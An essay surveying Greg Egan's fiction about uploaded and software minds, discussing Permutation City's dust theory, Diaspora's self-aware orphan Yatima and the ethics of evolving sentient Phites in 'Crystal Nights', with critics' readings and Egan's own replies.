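# Greg Egan's fiction of uploads and digital minds, 1994–2010

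## Permutation City (1994): people copied into software

Greg Egan (born 1961) is a science fiction writer from Perth, Western Australia. He has a degree in mathematics and worked as a computer programmer, mostly in support of medical research. He has written full-time since 1992 (Farr 1997, *Piffle interview*). Much of his fiction deals with uploading, which means scanning a person's brain in enough detail to run that person as software. Uploading relies on substrate independence, the view that a mind depends on the pattern of its processes and not on the material that carries them out. Egan accepts that view, and in his stories he mostly starts from it and works out the consequences.

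Two short stories led up to *Permutation City*. In "Learning to Be Me", nearly everyone carries a small computer, "the jewel", inside the skull. A second device compares the jewel's thoughts with the brain's and corrects the jewel until the two agree. At around thirty, most people have surgeons remove the brain and hand control of the body to the jewel. The narrator dreads the operation. Then the correcting device fails, his body stops obeying him, and he works out that he has been the jewel all along. "Dust" (1992), which Egan expanded into the novel, is about a man who wakes up as a simulation of himself and becomes the subject of his own experiments. Egan later said he wrote the story because he was bored with 1980s cyberpunk, which he thought squandered the philosophical side of virtual reality.

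### The life of a Copy

*Permutation City* (Egan, 1994) opens in June 2045, when Paul Durham wakes in his Sydney flat and realises that he is a Copy, a person running as software after a scan. In the novel, the technology began in medicine. Surgeons first rehearsed operations on generic software bodies, then on models of particular patients. By 2020 scanners could map single neurons and measure the connections between them in a living head. In 2024 a Boston neurosurgeon, John Vines, ran the first conscious Copy, of himself. Its first words were "This is like being buried alive", and it asked to get out. Vines shut it down, then repeated the same demonstration several times, reasoning that an identical rerun could cause no additional distress.

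Egan admitted in a 1998 interview that he had glossed over the difficulties of scanning. A scanner would have to find trillions of connections and measure the strength of each, and it might also need to record which genes are active in every cell.

Separate sub-programs imitate what a Copy's organs do, such as the liver and the thyroid gland. Only the neurons are simulated in fine detail, and no part of a Copy is simulated down to atoms or molecules. A patchwork of rules produces the taste of toast. The room around a Copy is detailed only where the Copy is looking.

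Even with these short cuts, the computers of 2045 cannot keep up with a living brain, and Durham's Copy runs seventeen times slower than the man he came from. A relative who slows down to match him spends half a week on an afternoon's visit. Money determines how fast a Copy runs and whether it runs at all. Thomas Riemann, a dead Frankfurt financier, lives on hardware that his own foundation owns. Poorer Copies bid against every other customer for processing time on an open exchange. When a weather-control project buys all the computing power on the market, a Copy named Peer stops for ten hours and notices nothing. *Attempting Immortality* (Farnell, 2000) borrows the novel's phrase "economics of ontology" for this arrangement, in which a Copy's existence is a running expense.

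In 2045 the law offers Copies little protection and does not recognize them as human. Every Copy must have a "bale-out" option, a command to shut itself down, but only because technical software standards require one. By 2050 rich Copies control most of the wealth they had in life and pay for lobbying that presents them as disabled people. Riemann's advisers expect Copies to gain full human rights in Europe by the early 2060s. Durham instead expects a backlash once Copies and flood victims compete for the same computers.

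Many Copies use the bale-out option. About 98 per cent of Copies are made from people who were very old or terminally ill, and 15 per cent of these decide soon after waking that they cannot live this way. Among Copies of the young and healthy, Egan puts the figure at 100 per cent. Durham's first four Copies all shut themselves down within fifteen minutes of their own time. The fifth understands why, because he remembers preparing for the scan by taking comfort in the man who would walk out of the clinic, and never seriously imagining that he would be the Copy. When he pulls the bale-out lever, it comes off in his hand, because his original could not risk another failure and has disabled it.

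Maria Deluca, a programmer, wants to pay for a scan of her dying mother, Francesca. Francesca believes that Copies are intelligent but refuses, because her sense of who she is does not include a program that someone may run years after her death. She says that whether a Copy is the same person as the original is a question of semantics, with no right answer. Egan seems to hold a similar view. In a 2009 interview he described a man who had lost all memory of his life, and agreed with the philosopher Mary Warnock that there is no right answer to whether the man is still the same person.

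Copies can also change what they want. Peer has edited out his desire for food, sleep, sex, company or a change of scene, and he spends his time climbing down an infinitely tall skyscraper. He has also installed false memories, so that seven minutes of climbing feel like a descent with no beginning. He saves moods as files and can switch to one called "clarity" when he has a decision to make. But he refuses to make himself content with everything. "Equanimity is death," he tells Kate, another Copy, who wants him to join her in a safer place. He points out that she could choose to stop worrying about safety, and then she would have no reason to go. Once a person can edit their desires, it is hard to say which desires should guide the editing, and Egan doesn't give Peer an answer.

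### The dust theory

Durham wants to learn something from Copies that no living person could find out. The public debate in the novel is about whether Copies are conscious. Sceptics point out that a simulated hurricane makes nobody wet. Durham thinks this debate is a distraction, because a Copy cannot doubt its own consciousness even though no outsider can prove it. The rest of the argument assumes that Copies have experiences, so a reader who denies this has no reason to accept it.

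The original Durham runs two identical Copies and gives both the same sights and sounds. One is a control, and he changes how the computer runs the other. Neither Copy knows which he is. Each has to count to ten. At the normal rate, the model passes through a thousand states for every second of the Copy's time, so the count takes ten thousand states.

First the computer produces the states in order, and the Copy counts normally. Durham then has it produce them backwards, starting with the state at the end of the tenth second, which already includes the memory of having counted, and ending with the opening "one". The Copy still experiences counting one, two, three. It also notices no difference when Durham runs the odd-numbered states followed by the even ones, then every tenth state in ten passes, then every hundredth in a hundred, and finally all ten thousand in a pseudo-random order.

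Paul, as Egan calls the Copy, concludes from this that his experience depends only on the pattern of the states, not on cause and effect between them. In a brain, or in a computer run normally, each state produces the next, so it is natural to suppose that this chain of causes holds a mind together. In the scattered run, the computer produces the states in an order unrelated to the order Paul lives through. If it produces D, B, C, E, A and he experiences A, B, C, D, E, then the order of production makes no difference to his experience.

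If that is right, nothing has to produce the pattern on purpose. Paul imagines a faulty computer that runs through random states for a thousand years. It is very unlikely ever to produce a coherent stretch of thought in the right order, but since order no longer matters, suitable states only have to occur somewhere, at some time. He raises the objection that, by the same reasoning, every large enough rock contains Michelangelo's *David*, which is absurd. He replies that a statue needs someone outside it to see where the stone ends, while a world with an observer in it already has someone inside to connect its scattered states.

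According to the dust theory, a mind's states make up one continuous experience however they are scattered in time and space. In the theory's full form, there is no underlying time or space. The universe is a set of unordered events, called the dust, and every observer finds in it the pattern that makes sense of their own existence.

By 2050 Durham has turned the theory into a sales pitch. He has been through a series of lives as a Copy, and after each shutdown he has woken to find some other explanation for what had happened to him. He concludes that a pattern which stops in one place carries on wherever its next state occurs, so a computer is useful only for starting a world. He plans to design a world with exact rules, run its opening moments and switch the machine off. He believes the later states will exist somewhere in the dust, and the inhabitants will live through them. He offers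 rich Copies a second version of themselves in this world for two million ecus each, with no hardware to maintain.

The world is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change state in steps, with one fixed rule applied to each cell and its neighbours. Durham calls it the TVC universe, after Turing, von Neumann and a fictional Chiang. It keeps building more of itself, so its computing power grows without limit. Durham commissions a city for the Copies from the designer Malcolm Carter, who hides Peer and Kate in the spare calculations.

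Durham hires Maria to design a planet in the Autoverse, a simulated world with its own simple chemistry. She is an expert on it and has just bred the first bacterium there that adapts by natural selection. He asks her for a seed organism and an environment in which it could evolve into complex life. A computer able to run such a planet would have to be far larger than the planet, so Maria assumes the job is a thought experiment.

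### Objections, and Egan's answers

*The Dust Theory* (2007) collects Egan's replies to objections that readers had repeated for years. He first concedes that the experiments could not happen as he wrote them. To find the Copy's state at the tenth second, a computer would almost certainly have to work through the thousands of states before it. He left this out to spare the reader a further complication. One correspondent suggested a mathematical short cut, an algorithm called Hashlife, which can skip huge numbers of steps in some cellular automata, but Egan doubts that it would help with anything as complex as a human body.

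He does offer a version that could work. The computer goes through the ten seconds in order, but in an encoding so obscure that no onlooker could recognise it, and then converts the results into the ordinary encoding in any order. This rescues the experiment but somewhat weakens Durham's argument, because the computer has already run the whole sequence in the proper order, with each state producing the next. Anyone who thinks causation matters can say that the Copy's experience took place then, and that the scattered states are only a record of it in a different order.

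Egan agrees that the experiments prove nothing, so the case for the dust theory rests on argument alone. Both Copies must end in the same state, because both computations solve the same equations. In the novel, Durham illustrates this by pointing out that (1 + 2) + 3 equals 1 + (2 + 3). The Copy would therefore report that everything felt normal even if he had felt nothing between "one" and "ten". Paul partly sees this during the trial. He presses a cut on his arm, feels it sting, and reflects that pain is more than the memory of pain. But he can pass that observation to anyone outside, or even to his later self, only as a memory.

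The most common objection to the dust theory is that a series of states can be conscious only if each state really causes the next. Egan replies that, under the theory, causation is nothing more than correlation between states, so demanding a real causal link assumes the theory is false. I think he is right about the objection as people usually put it, though his reply also assumes a good deal.

 

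The idea that causation is only regular correlation goes back to David Hume, but Hume's events have places in time, so one kind can regularly follow another. The dust has no order until someone picks one, and with a free choice of order almost any correlation will turn up. Reading ten thousand scattered events as Durham counting to ten requires a list of the order of the events and the brain state each one represents, and that list is as long as the simulation. With a long enough list, two events would be enough to represent any life, which suggests that the pattern comes from the list rather than the dust. Durham would answer that nobody outside has to hold the list, because the observer inside connects the events. People who accept the dust theory and people who reject it probably disagree mainly about whether this answers the objection or only repeats the theory.

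Egan takes the theory "not very seriously", although he has yet to hear a convincing refutation on purely logical grounds. He doubts it on empirical grounds. An observer needs only enough order to keep a mind going. If every arrangement of the dust that contains an observer is real, those in which a mind persists amid chaos would outnumber, by billions to one, those in which the same simple laws hold everywhere. A typical observer should therefore see chaos, but we see uniform laws. The argument requires a way of counting arrangements, which is hard to define when there are infinitely many, but a defender of the theory who rejects the counting must still explain why the world is so regular.

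Similar ideas have come from outside fiction. Egan calls the ideas in the roboticist Hans Moravec's essay *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence* essentially identical to the dust theory. The physicist Max Tegmark proposed in the late 1990s that every mathematical structure exists physically. Like the dust theory, his proposal makes all possible worlds real and has to explain why ours is so orderly. But a mathematical structure has its internal relations built in, whereas the dust has none until an observer finds them.

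### The Garden of Eden

After so many lives with so many explanations, Durham wants proof that he is sane. He starts the TVC universe in a "Garden-of-Eden configuration", a state that the automaton's rule cannot produce from any earlier state. Inside, he could trace the history of his world back to that state and no further. Only one history would then account for his experience, so he could not wake to a different explanation, such as a delusion or a hidden outer computer.

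In 2009 Egan added a correction from the mathematician Yair Glasner. A toy automaton with three cells in a ring, each holding 0 or 1, is enough to show the problem. At every step a cell becomes 1 if it and its right-hand neighbour are both 1, and 0 otherwise.

- The state 011 is a Garden of Eden. To produce it, the second and third cells would both have to become 1, which requires all three cells to be 1 already, and 111 only ever produces 111.
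- From 011 the automaton goes to 010, and from there to 000.
- An inhabitant at 010 can still prove where the world began, since only 011 leads there.
- An inhabitant at 000 cannot. The states 010 and 100 both lead to 000, as do 001 and 000 itself.

In a ring this small, counting explains the loss. Each of the eight states has one successor, so if some state is not the successor of any state, at least two states must share a successor. This counting argument does not work for an infinite grid, but a theorem of Edward Moore and John Myhill shows that a rule that leaves some states unreachable must also send some pairs of different states to the same successor. The unreachable states that let Durham recognise a beginning therefore guarantee that some histories merge. His own state might have only one possible past, but he cannot count on it.

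### The ending, and Farnell's criticism

The launch succeeds, at least for those inside. The original Durham kills himself, and the Copies wake in the TVC universe, which they call Elysium. Life evolves on Maria's planet and produces the Lambertians, insect-like beings that think in swarms. Egan later regretted ignoring the suffering this plan would involve. The Elysians decide to reveal themselves as creators. The Lambertians consider the idea and reject it, because they have found laws that explain their world without any creator. Their explanation is better than the one the Elysians live by, and starts to displace it. The rules of the TVC universe fail, the city collapses, and the survivors escape into a new Garden-of-Eden configuration. Durham has had enough of living, but Maria persuades him to come, and he remakes himself into someone willing to go on.

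This contradicts the dust theory, under which any arrangement that contains observers should persist. Egan intended the contradiction. He felt that the real universe is more coherent than the theory demands, so something else must be going on, but he could never make this objection precise. The contest between the two worlds turns this argument from orderliness into a plot. Egan admits that the argument is not very rigorous, and he offers no principle for deciding which of two explanations wins, or why.

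Farnell reads the ending differently, as a judgement on the wish to live forever. He argues that identity depends on having a body that acts on its surroundings and on other bodies, and that the Copies have only pictures of bodies, in streets that are only a backdrop. Peer can pull out his own heart while talking to Kate and feel nothing that matters. Riemann, who feels guilty about an old crime, cuts himself repeatedly, but his skin always heals. Farnell also objects that Egan ties the women, especially Maria, to the body, while the men give theirs up easily. He finds that immortality brings the Elysians repetition and a loss of self, until Peer, Riemann and Durham each choose some kind of ending.

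Some of this is persuasive. Peer fills endless time with interests that software picks for him at random, and it is hard to say what makes the later Peers the same person as the first. Other parts rest on premises that Egan rejects. Farnell holds that digital processes cannot reproduce the experience of having a body, and he cites the physicist Roger Penrose, who argues that consciousness involves something no algorithm can supply. Egan said in a 1998 interview that intuition had misled Penrose. If Farnell is right about this, the Copies were never conscious, and we can learn nothing about immortality from their boredom and guilt.

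The novel's opening also fits Farnell's reading badly. Paul stands in simulated sunlight and feels its warmth on his skin and a bodily urge to go on living, whatever he thinks of the processors running him. Egan also said in 2009 that he was as much in favour of universal immortality as anyone. Farnell acknowledges that the Copies' fate is uncertain, since nothing in the story rules out the second Garden of Eden lasting.

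## Diaspora (1997): a society of software people

In *Diaspora*, people have lived as software for nine centuries, whereas the Copies of *Permutation City* wake up horrified, partly because hardly anyone has lived that way before. Egan said in a January 1998 interview that he wanted to show such a world through an insider, so that being software would seem normal and having a body "very strange and limiting". He expected this to put some readers off, because he thought a character who has no problem with being software might be even more disturbing than one who suffers.

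Egan told Farr that when the novel opens in 2975, a major branch of our descendants consists of conscious software. Most people are citizens, software people who live in a polis, a computer that houses a whole society. Gleisners are also software, but they run in robot bodies and insist on living at the pace of the physical world. Fleshers still have biological bodies. According to Yee's review *Diaspora* (2000), some fleshers, the "statics", have stayed close to the ancestral form, while others, the "exuberants", have re-engineered themselves. In Atlanta, a community of "Bridgers" alters its own minds in small steps to form a chain of intermediates between exuberants who have grown too different to understand one another.

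Each polis has a charter that sets out its goals, and citizens who come to disagree with it can move to another. Konishi polis lies 200 metres under the Siberian tundra, and its citizens care mainly about mathematics. The citizens of Carter-Zimmerman polis study the physical universe. Citizens think roughly a thousand times as fast as fleshers. Most have no gender, and Egan gives them the pronouns ve, ver and vis.

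### Growing a mind from a seed

Some citizens began as fleshers, but Konishi also grows new ones. The novel's opening chapter, *Orphanogenesis*, follows one of them from a string of code to its first thought about itself (Egan, 1997). A non-sentient program called the conceptory makes children for citizens who want them. About once every thirty years it also makes an orphan, a citizen without parents, to try out new designs.

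A citizen grows from a "mind seed" of a billion six-bit fields. Each field can hold one of 64 instruction codes, and the whole seed comes to six billion bits, or about 750 megabytes. These numbers match human DNA, from which the founders of the polis translated the first seeds. Cells read genes in groups of three letters, with 64 possible combinations, and the roughly three billion letters of the human genome would make about a billion groups.

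The conceptory sorts the fields by what it knows about them:

- In an infrastructure field, only one code works. These fields build the architecture that all citizens share.
- A trait field has several safe codes with known effects, which range from basic temperament to differences that hardly matter.
- In an indeterminate field, the conceptory has tried only one code and cannot predict what the others would do.

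For an orphan, the conceptory picks safe trait codes at random, then fills a thousand indeterminate fields at random too. A thousand fields with 64 options each allow about 10<sup>1806</sup> combinations, so it will only ever try a tiny sample. It also can't work out the results beforehand, because the instructions form fifteen million small programs, called shapers, which all affect one another. For most untried changes, the only reliable way to predict the result would be to run every computation that the growing mind performs, which would mean growing the mind.

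The mind grows much like an embryo. The seed's first instructions fill an empty three-dimensional memory space with forty overlapping waves of numbers, until most places have a distinctive pattern around them. The seed then scatters a hundred identical copies of itself through this space. One instruction makes each copy jump to a different part of the code depending on the pattern nearby, so each begins to build a different region of the mind, much as cells in a flower bud become petals or stamens in response to chemical cues. By the eighth round, there are a hundred trillion copies.

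Some of the copies then send meaningless pulses through the half-built networks, while shapers strip out surplus connections and keep the junctions where enough pulses arrive together. By the two-hundredth iteration the orphan has two input channels, distant descendants of sight and hearing, and begins requesting data from the polis library. Its built-in drives towards novelty and repetition together stop it from calling up the same picture of a lion forever or skipping about at random.

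By the five-hundredth iteration the orphan has ten thousand detectors, each tuned to one image or word, and detectors that often fire together become linked. When a lion's shape sets off its detector, the linked detectors for the word "lion" and for chasing antelope begin to fire early, so the orphan now expects things as well as recognising them. By the thousandth iteration the links have developed into "symbols", which can set one another off with no lion in view. By the two-thousandth, the symbols compete for the output channels, which are wired internally to the inputs, so the orphan hears whichever symbols win, such as "Lion chasing antelope." According to Egan it now has a simple stream of consciousness, but no idea that it exists.

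### How the orphan discovers itself

After about five thousand iterations, the orphan goes looking for something that will answer it. It finds a public square and pesters three citizens, Inoshiro, Gabriel and Blanca, by copying their looks and words. They teach it a naming game in which they point at each other in turn. When Gabriel points at the orphan, it moves its viewpoint back and sees the figure it has been projecting all along. It takes this figure for a fourth citizen, which it later names Yatima, and then becomes self-aware in stages.

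1. The orphan forms a symbol for the fourth citizen. Because that figure always does what the orphan intends, the symbol comes to include a summary of the orphan's own aims. This is its first model of a mind.
2. Its symbol for Inoshiro copies the model and predicts that Inoshiro will also follow the orphan's plans. Inoshiro never does. The link to the orphan's aims withers, which leaves a separate model that can represent what Inoshiro wants.
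3. Citizens gather to watch the gleisners deflect an asteroid. The orphan supposes that they expect the rock to jump about, as Blanca does in a game, and it flies ahead of the rock to show them the true path. Its model of Yatima now includes beliefs about other people's beliefs, and its models of the others acquire the same feature.
4. The crowd, it turns out, needed no such help. Gabriel asks why Inoshiro thinks Yatima did it, and the orphan replies that it doesn't know what Inoshiro thinks. Yatima's thoughts are the only ones it can be certain of.
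5. By now the orphan's mind holds duplicates, since Yatima's beliefs about Blanca are the same as the orphan's own. The duplicates drop out. The model of Yatima's mind is no longer a small sketch but a bundle of connections leading back to the whole mind. For a moment there is an endless regress, in which I think that Yatima thinks that I think, and then it settles into "I am thinking".

The orphan had already learnt to call the figure "I", but Egan dismisses that as grammar.

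The chapter dramatises a self-model theory of consciousness, in which a mind becomes aware of itself by using a model of itself in its thinking. Douglas Hofstadter has described the self as a loop of this kind. The competing symbols, with no central observer, resemble the philosopher Daniel Dennett's account of consciousness. As dog-envier observes in *curious notes*, Dennett's premises have coincided with Egan's more than once. Egan's version also requires other people, because the orphan can single out its own thoughts only after it has been wrong about theirs.

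Egan's account of the orphan's development shows how a system could come to represent and report its own thoughts, but it doesn't explain why this should feel like anything. A sceptic could accept every stage and still hold that the finished system only produces the words "I know what I'm thinking". Egan offers no separate argument against the sceptic here. He gives the orphan a stream of consciousness at the two-thousandth iteration without saying what makes it conscious. He does reject the view that a self built from parts is an illusion. In a 2009 interview he said that the self can exist even if people are badly mistaken about its details.

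### The right to be left alone

The conceptory repeatedly compares the orphan's architecture with the polis's definition of self-awareness. On the 5,023rd check, the orphan meets every criterion and immediately becomes a citizen. The conceptory gives the orphan, Yatima, a signature made of two enormous numbers, one public and one private. To verify Yatima's identity, Blanca encodes a random number with the public half. Only someone with the private half can decode the number and send back the right answer. The conceptory also hands over the virtual machine in which Yatima grew. This becomes Yatima's "exoself", which Yatima can reprogram freely and no other software can touch. At this point Egan switches from calling the orphan "it" to "ve".

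From this point nobody may interfere with Yatima's mind without consent, a rule built into the deepest level of the polis. A citizen who goes mad may be too damaged to authorise help, or even to choose death, and could stay confused and in pain for teratau, each of which lasts about thirty years for a flesher but more than thirty thousand for the citizen. Egan calls this "an inalienable right to madness and suffering", and says it cannot be separated from the right to solitude and peace.

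There is a good case for such a strict rule when people are software. Anyone who can edit a mind to cure it can also edit it to make it obedient, and the edited person may then sincerely approve. In *Permutation City*, Durham disables his own Copy's ability to shut himself down and experiments on him, which nobody could do to a citizen of Konishi. An exception for madness would require someone with the authority to declare a citizen mad and the power to change ver, and the rule exists so that nobody has that power.

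The burden falls hardest on orphans, who never agreed to carry a thousand untested codes. A sane adult could perhaps consent by programming an exoself in advance to restore an earlier backup if things went wrong, but a newborn has had no chance to do this.

The citizens know the danger, so they have set the conceptory to stop an orphan's growth at the first sign of damage. Repair is rarely a good alternative, because a small fix may clash with the rest of the mind, and a thorough one may amount to replacing the mind with parts cloned from healthy ones. But the orphan has a stream of consciousness for some three thousand iterations before it has any rights, and the conceptory may end its life at any point in that time. If experience is enough to give a being moral claims, Konishi starts protecting orphans much too late.

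### Outlooks and the loss of Inoshiro

Yatima and Inoshiro borrow abandoned gleisner bodies and visit the Bridgers in Atlanta. Twenty-one years later, according to the synopsis on Greg Egan's website, gravitational waves show that two nearby neutron stars are about to collide, seven million years earlier than predicted, and flood the Earth with gamma rays. The two friends return to warn the fleshers, many of whom suspect a trick to force them into the polises. The burst leaves the Earth in ruins. Ellis (2014) notes in *Recovered Writing* that a few dying fleshers enter the polis without giving permission. The rule against interference does not extend to people outside the polises.

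Inoshiro cannot bear what happened and turns to an outlook, a piece of software that installs a set of values and tastes. Yatima once tried a temporary one to appreciate a work of art, and felt the balance between vis thoughts shift. Inoshiro's outlook instils beliefs about the self and the futility of striving, and makes the user endorse them permanently, so no argument can change the user's mind. Yatima thinks, "What you are now is not Inoshiro", but accepts that nobody has the right to reverse the choice.

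Ellis uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea that people have free will when they can have the will they want. On this view Inoshiro freely made a choice that ended that freedom, and Ellis compares the act to suicide. The comparison fits Yatima's loss, but unlike someone who has died, the new Inoshiro can be consulted, is content and would refuse to be changed back. Because the old Inoshiro wanted the outlook and the new one wants to keep it, Yatima cannot object on grounds of consent. Peer, in *Permutation City*, stopped short of this kind of contentment and so remained open to further change.

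Other citizens use outlooks with less drastic results. One group relies on them to stay sane and joyful while remaining awake throughout an interstellar voyage. Hermann, who became software in the twenty-first century, has remade vis personality so often that ve claims to be vis own great-great-grandchild.

### A thousand copies

Yatima leaves Konishi for Carter-Zimmerman, whose citizens want to know why their physics failed to predict the collision. The polis sends a thousand copies of itself towards other stars, with copies of the citizens who choose to go. *Mammoth Books Presents Wang's Carpets* (Egan, 2012) shows the copying through a citizen named Paolo Venetti. It is a reissue of the 1995 story that Egan reworked as a chapter of the novel.

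Paolo sits in a bath, waiting for a bell whose number of chimes will indicate where he is and what his ship has found. One chime means that he is the Paolo who stayed on Earth, two that the ship has reached a lifeless system, and three that it has found life. Four, five and six mean intelligent aliens, a technological civilisation and spacefarers, respectively. The voyage takes no time for him. He has chosen in advance which discoveries are worth waking for, and more than half the polis would have slept through a lifeless system. He hears three chimes and laughs with delight.

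Unlike Durham's Copy, Paolo is ready to be any of his copies, and nothing in the story marks the one on Earth as the real Paolo. This is easier for him because the people he cares about live in the same polis, so the Paolo on Earth would have lost none of them. A Copy in *Permutation City*, by contrast, wakes up cut off from the life he remembers.

Before deciding whether to wake in a lifeless system, Paolo runs a model of himself that can predict his reactions but cannot think. This seems to conflict with the opening chapter, where predicting a mind usually means creating it. Paolo can probably avoid this because he needs only a rough forecast of a mind whose habits he already knows. Egan doesn't say how accurate such a model could become before it was a second Paolo.

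Once the ships separate, the copies live different lives, light years apart, though Yee notes that clones can merge again in some circumstances. Yatima's signature would not show which of two clones was Yatima, because an exact copy would have the same private number unless the polis issued a new one. One reviewer complained that the novel skips the philosophy of copying. In a July 1998 interview, Egan granted that this might be fair, since a novel has to stand alone, but said he had explored those questions so often that he saw no point in going over them again.

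### Remote characters and missing danger

Yee found the ideas about minds more interesting than the physics, but felt that none of the characters "ever really comes to life". Egan agreed in 1998 that the characters were further from him and his readers than any he had written before, and said he was trying to be honest about the future. He argued that people who can reshape themselves at will would not spend century after century imitating us, and that writers who insist on relatable characters end up pretending that nothing important will change.

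Other critics have made the opposite complaint, that Egan's software people are ordinary humans in virtual reality. Burnham and Raven discuss this charge in *Roundtable on Greg Egan*, where Raven answers that readers could not relate to anyone stranger. The critic Russell Letson adds that Egan has to follow the characters who stay recognisable, and gives only glimpses of those who change beyond that. Egan said much the same in 2009, explaining that he keeps his characters' moment-to-moment thinking close to ours because there is little point in a novel about experiences that readers would struggle to relate to. I think this weakens his first defence, because if he already adjusts the future so that readers can follow it, honesty does not explain why the characters lack personality.

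Readers also told Egan that backups remove the drama, since it is hard to fear for someone who is almost impossible to kill. He replied in a 2009 interview that the logic was "non-negotiable", because people who become software will make backups. He told readers who need characters to be as vulnerable as themselves to "get over it". In another interview that year, he compared characters with backups to someone who has moved from a country with endemic violence and high infant mortality to one without them. He said that person would laugh if asked whether they missed their human frailty.

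In *Diaspora*, backups do not protect software people from every loss. Most of the fleshers, who have no backups, die in the first disaster. Konishi stores copies of its citizens throughout the solar system, but Yatima cannot overwrite Inoshiro with an old copy because the polis forbids that kind of interference. Later the travellers discover that an older civilisation encoded a warning of a worse disaster in the matter of a planet. Backups around the Sun would not survive this one, because the only escape is to leave the visible universe.

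## "Crystal Nights" (2008) and Zendegi (2010): the ethics of making minds

In a January 1998 interview, Egan said he was fairly sure that conscious software would exist within his lifetime. He thought it might be a simulated lizard or something that programmers evolved in a computer. He worried that they might create it without knowing and make it suffer a lot. Laboratories might replace animal experiments with simulations, some of which could feel as much pain as a rat. At the time, he listed evolution as one of several routes to conscious software and did not particularly object to it.

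By 2007, Egan's greatest regret about *Permutation City* was his uncritical treatment of Durham's plan to let intelligent life evolve in the Autoverse. Some years after the book came out, he had realised that anyone who really did this would have to be "utterly morally bankrupt", because billions of sentient creatures would struggle and die on the way from microbes to intelligence. Our own ancestors went through the same thing, but he denied that this gives us the right to inflict it on anyone else. He did not object to genetic algorithms that breed simple programs for narrow tasks, but he said that breeding, assessing and killing millions of sentient programs would be "an abomination", and that an AI made that way would have every right to despise its makers.

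A year later Egan (2008), in *Crystal Nights*, wrote about a man who does exactly this and has a reason ready at every step.

### Cliff's case and Dehghani's replies

Daniel Cliff made his first billion from a social network for children aged three and under. He now owns a processor built from a single optical crystal, vastly faster than any other computer, that costs hundreds of millions of dollars. He invites Julie Dehghani, whom he considers the best AI researcher of her generation, to use it to create a conscious, human-level AI. She tells him that speed won't help because she lacks the necessary insight. Cliff points out that evolution produced the only consciousness we know of, and says he wants to repeat the process with better-directed selection.

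She is appalled, and he tries to persuade her with four claims:

1. Existence is a benefit. Dehghani is glad to be alive in spite of what her ancestors went through.
2. He can keep the suffering down. Natural selection is blind, whereas she would be free to step in whenever she liked.
3. If he doesn't do it, someone with far worse intentions will, and whoever succeeds first will be unstoppable.
4. He can choose what the new minds are like, and will select those that are happy to be alive and grateful to their creator.

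Dehghani answers the first argument by saying that nobody deliberately inflicted our ancestors' suffering, and that we could not have come into existence any other way. The first half of her reply succeeds, because no one is to blame for unguided evolution, whereas Cliff would be to blame for his version. The second half is weaker, because a different method would produce different minds, so Cliff's creatures couldn't have existed any other way either. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem: it is hard to say how an act wrongs someone who would not exist without it, provided their life is worth living. But many of Cliff's creatures will starve, and their lives may well not be worth living. The survivors' gratitude can't make up for the harm to those who starve, who are different creatures.

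Dehghani is just as shocked by the offer to minimise suffering, and asks what right they have to inflict any. Taken literally, her objection would rule out having children, and probably her own research too, since any mind may suffer. A defender of Cliff could fairly ask her how much suffering would be too much.

On the race, she asks how the mere existence of his project would stop someone worse from carrying out theirs. Cliff can answer that being first would stop them, so her question doesn't refute him. His claim depends on whether there really is a race that one side can win outright. In reply to the fourth claim, she says he may face a trade-off between superhuman minds and minds that wag their tails when he scratches them behind the ears.

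She leaves, saying it would be better to take a thousand years and get it right. For a while, Cliff thinks she is holding out for a higher salary.

### Deletion and famine

Cliff hires Lucien Crace instead, and they breed the Phites, crab-like creatures in a simulated world called Sapphire. A Phite's body is made of visible beads that it can rearrange, so Phites can copy useful organs from one another. Some blue Phites cut open a living pink one and study how it breathes. Cliff feels a twinge of sympathy but doubts that the pink Phite is any more conscious than a crab. He selects the blues and the pinks to inherit the planet, and Lucien erases the other ten million Phites in an instant.

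Cliff justifies this by saying that it must be the most painless extinction in history, and that he can't pay half a billion dollars for a new crystal to house every side branch. If he is right about their minds, the extinction is the most defensible thing he does. Someone who thinks death harms only creatures with hopes for the future could accept it.

The famines are much harder to defend. After two years the Phites are at least as intelligent as chimpanzees and can work out what other Phites know, but they have no language. To make planning and communication matters of survival, Lucien blights their crops and introduces new foods that are difficult to get. Hundreds of millions of tribes starve. Cliff considers changing the Phites' bodies to make them die faster, but Lucien points out that this would cut short a period of "intense motivation". Cliff cannot excuse the hunger as an unwanted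 side effect, because he is using it to motivate the Phites.

Cliff tells himself that well-fed Phites would stay stupid for ever, and that their suffering is shallow, like the reflex that pulls a hand from a flame. The Phites are not yet the equals of humans, but animals can suffer from hunger without being our equals, and Cliff has no measurement to support the comparison with a reflex. He is in the position Egan described in 1998, unsure whether his software can suffer, and each time he decides in his own favour.

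### Grief, and the end of births

One night Lucien wakes Cliff to tell him that the Phites are talking. Software translates their speech by tracking information through their simulated brains, and Cliff looks down an alphabetical list of topics. The only entry under G is "Grief", with conversations about dead children, parents and friends. He orders an end to death at once. He does not consider himself a monster, and will not slaughter beings as conscious as he is, or let them die "naturally" when he writes the rules of their world.

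This is a real change of heart, but the Phites had probably begun to grieve before the software could translate what they were saying. Cliff protects them only once he notices their grief, much as Konishi polis in *Diaspora* protects an orphan only once it passes the test for self-awareness.

Cliff cuts the Phites' fertility to zero because, being immortal, they would soon fill every crystal he can afford. Phites reproduce by pooling spare beads and sculpting them into an infant, but now the sculptures never come alive, which Egan compares to one stillbirth after another. Cliff alters their instincts, yet many couples keep trying. Some compose laments, and others kill themselves. Cliff justifies the infertility by the lack of room, and by the prospect that the Phites will have children again once they understand the outside world well enough to build better hardware. Childlessness thus replaces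 famine as a motive for progress, though he also leaves them hungry enough to keep improving their farming and trade.

### Control, and what it costs

Cliff had meant to breed the Phites for loyalty by killing the disloyal ones. He will no longer do that, so he decides to control which ideas spread among them instead. A program that Lucien names the Thought Police suppresses the laments and promotes mathematics, science and the idea that Phites should improve their own brains. Cliff believes he could never trust them otherwise.

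The last of those ideas works so well that the "boosted" Phites adopt a dense new language the translation software can't follow. Cliff freezes Sapphire and hires a dozen more linguists, who make no progress in six months. The Phites who invented boosting had felt the effects of thousands of small changes to their own brains, and had put little of what they learnt into words. This is a slightly different form of Dehghani's trade-off, since the cleverer Cliff makes his creatures, the less he can check whether they are loyal. He has to rely on a minority who refuse the boost and can pass on simplified news.

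Cliff wants an informant, so he reveals himself to Primo, a boosted Phite who has guessed that a computer might contain a whole world. Primo asks whether Cliff stopped the Phites from having children and whether he could have saved Primo's parents. Cliff admits that he stopped the Phites from having children, and offers to bring Primo's parents back when he has a bigger computer. He can't do the same for earlier generations because he didn't keep the necessary records.

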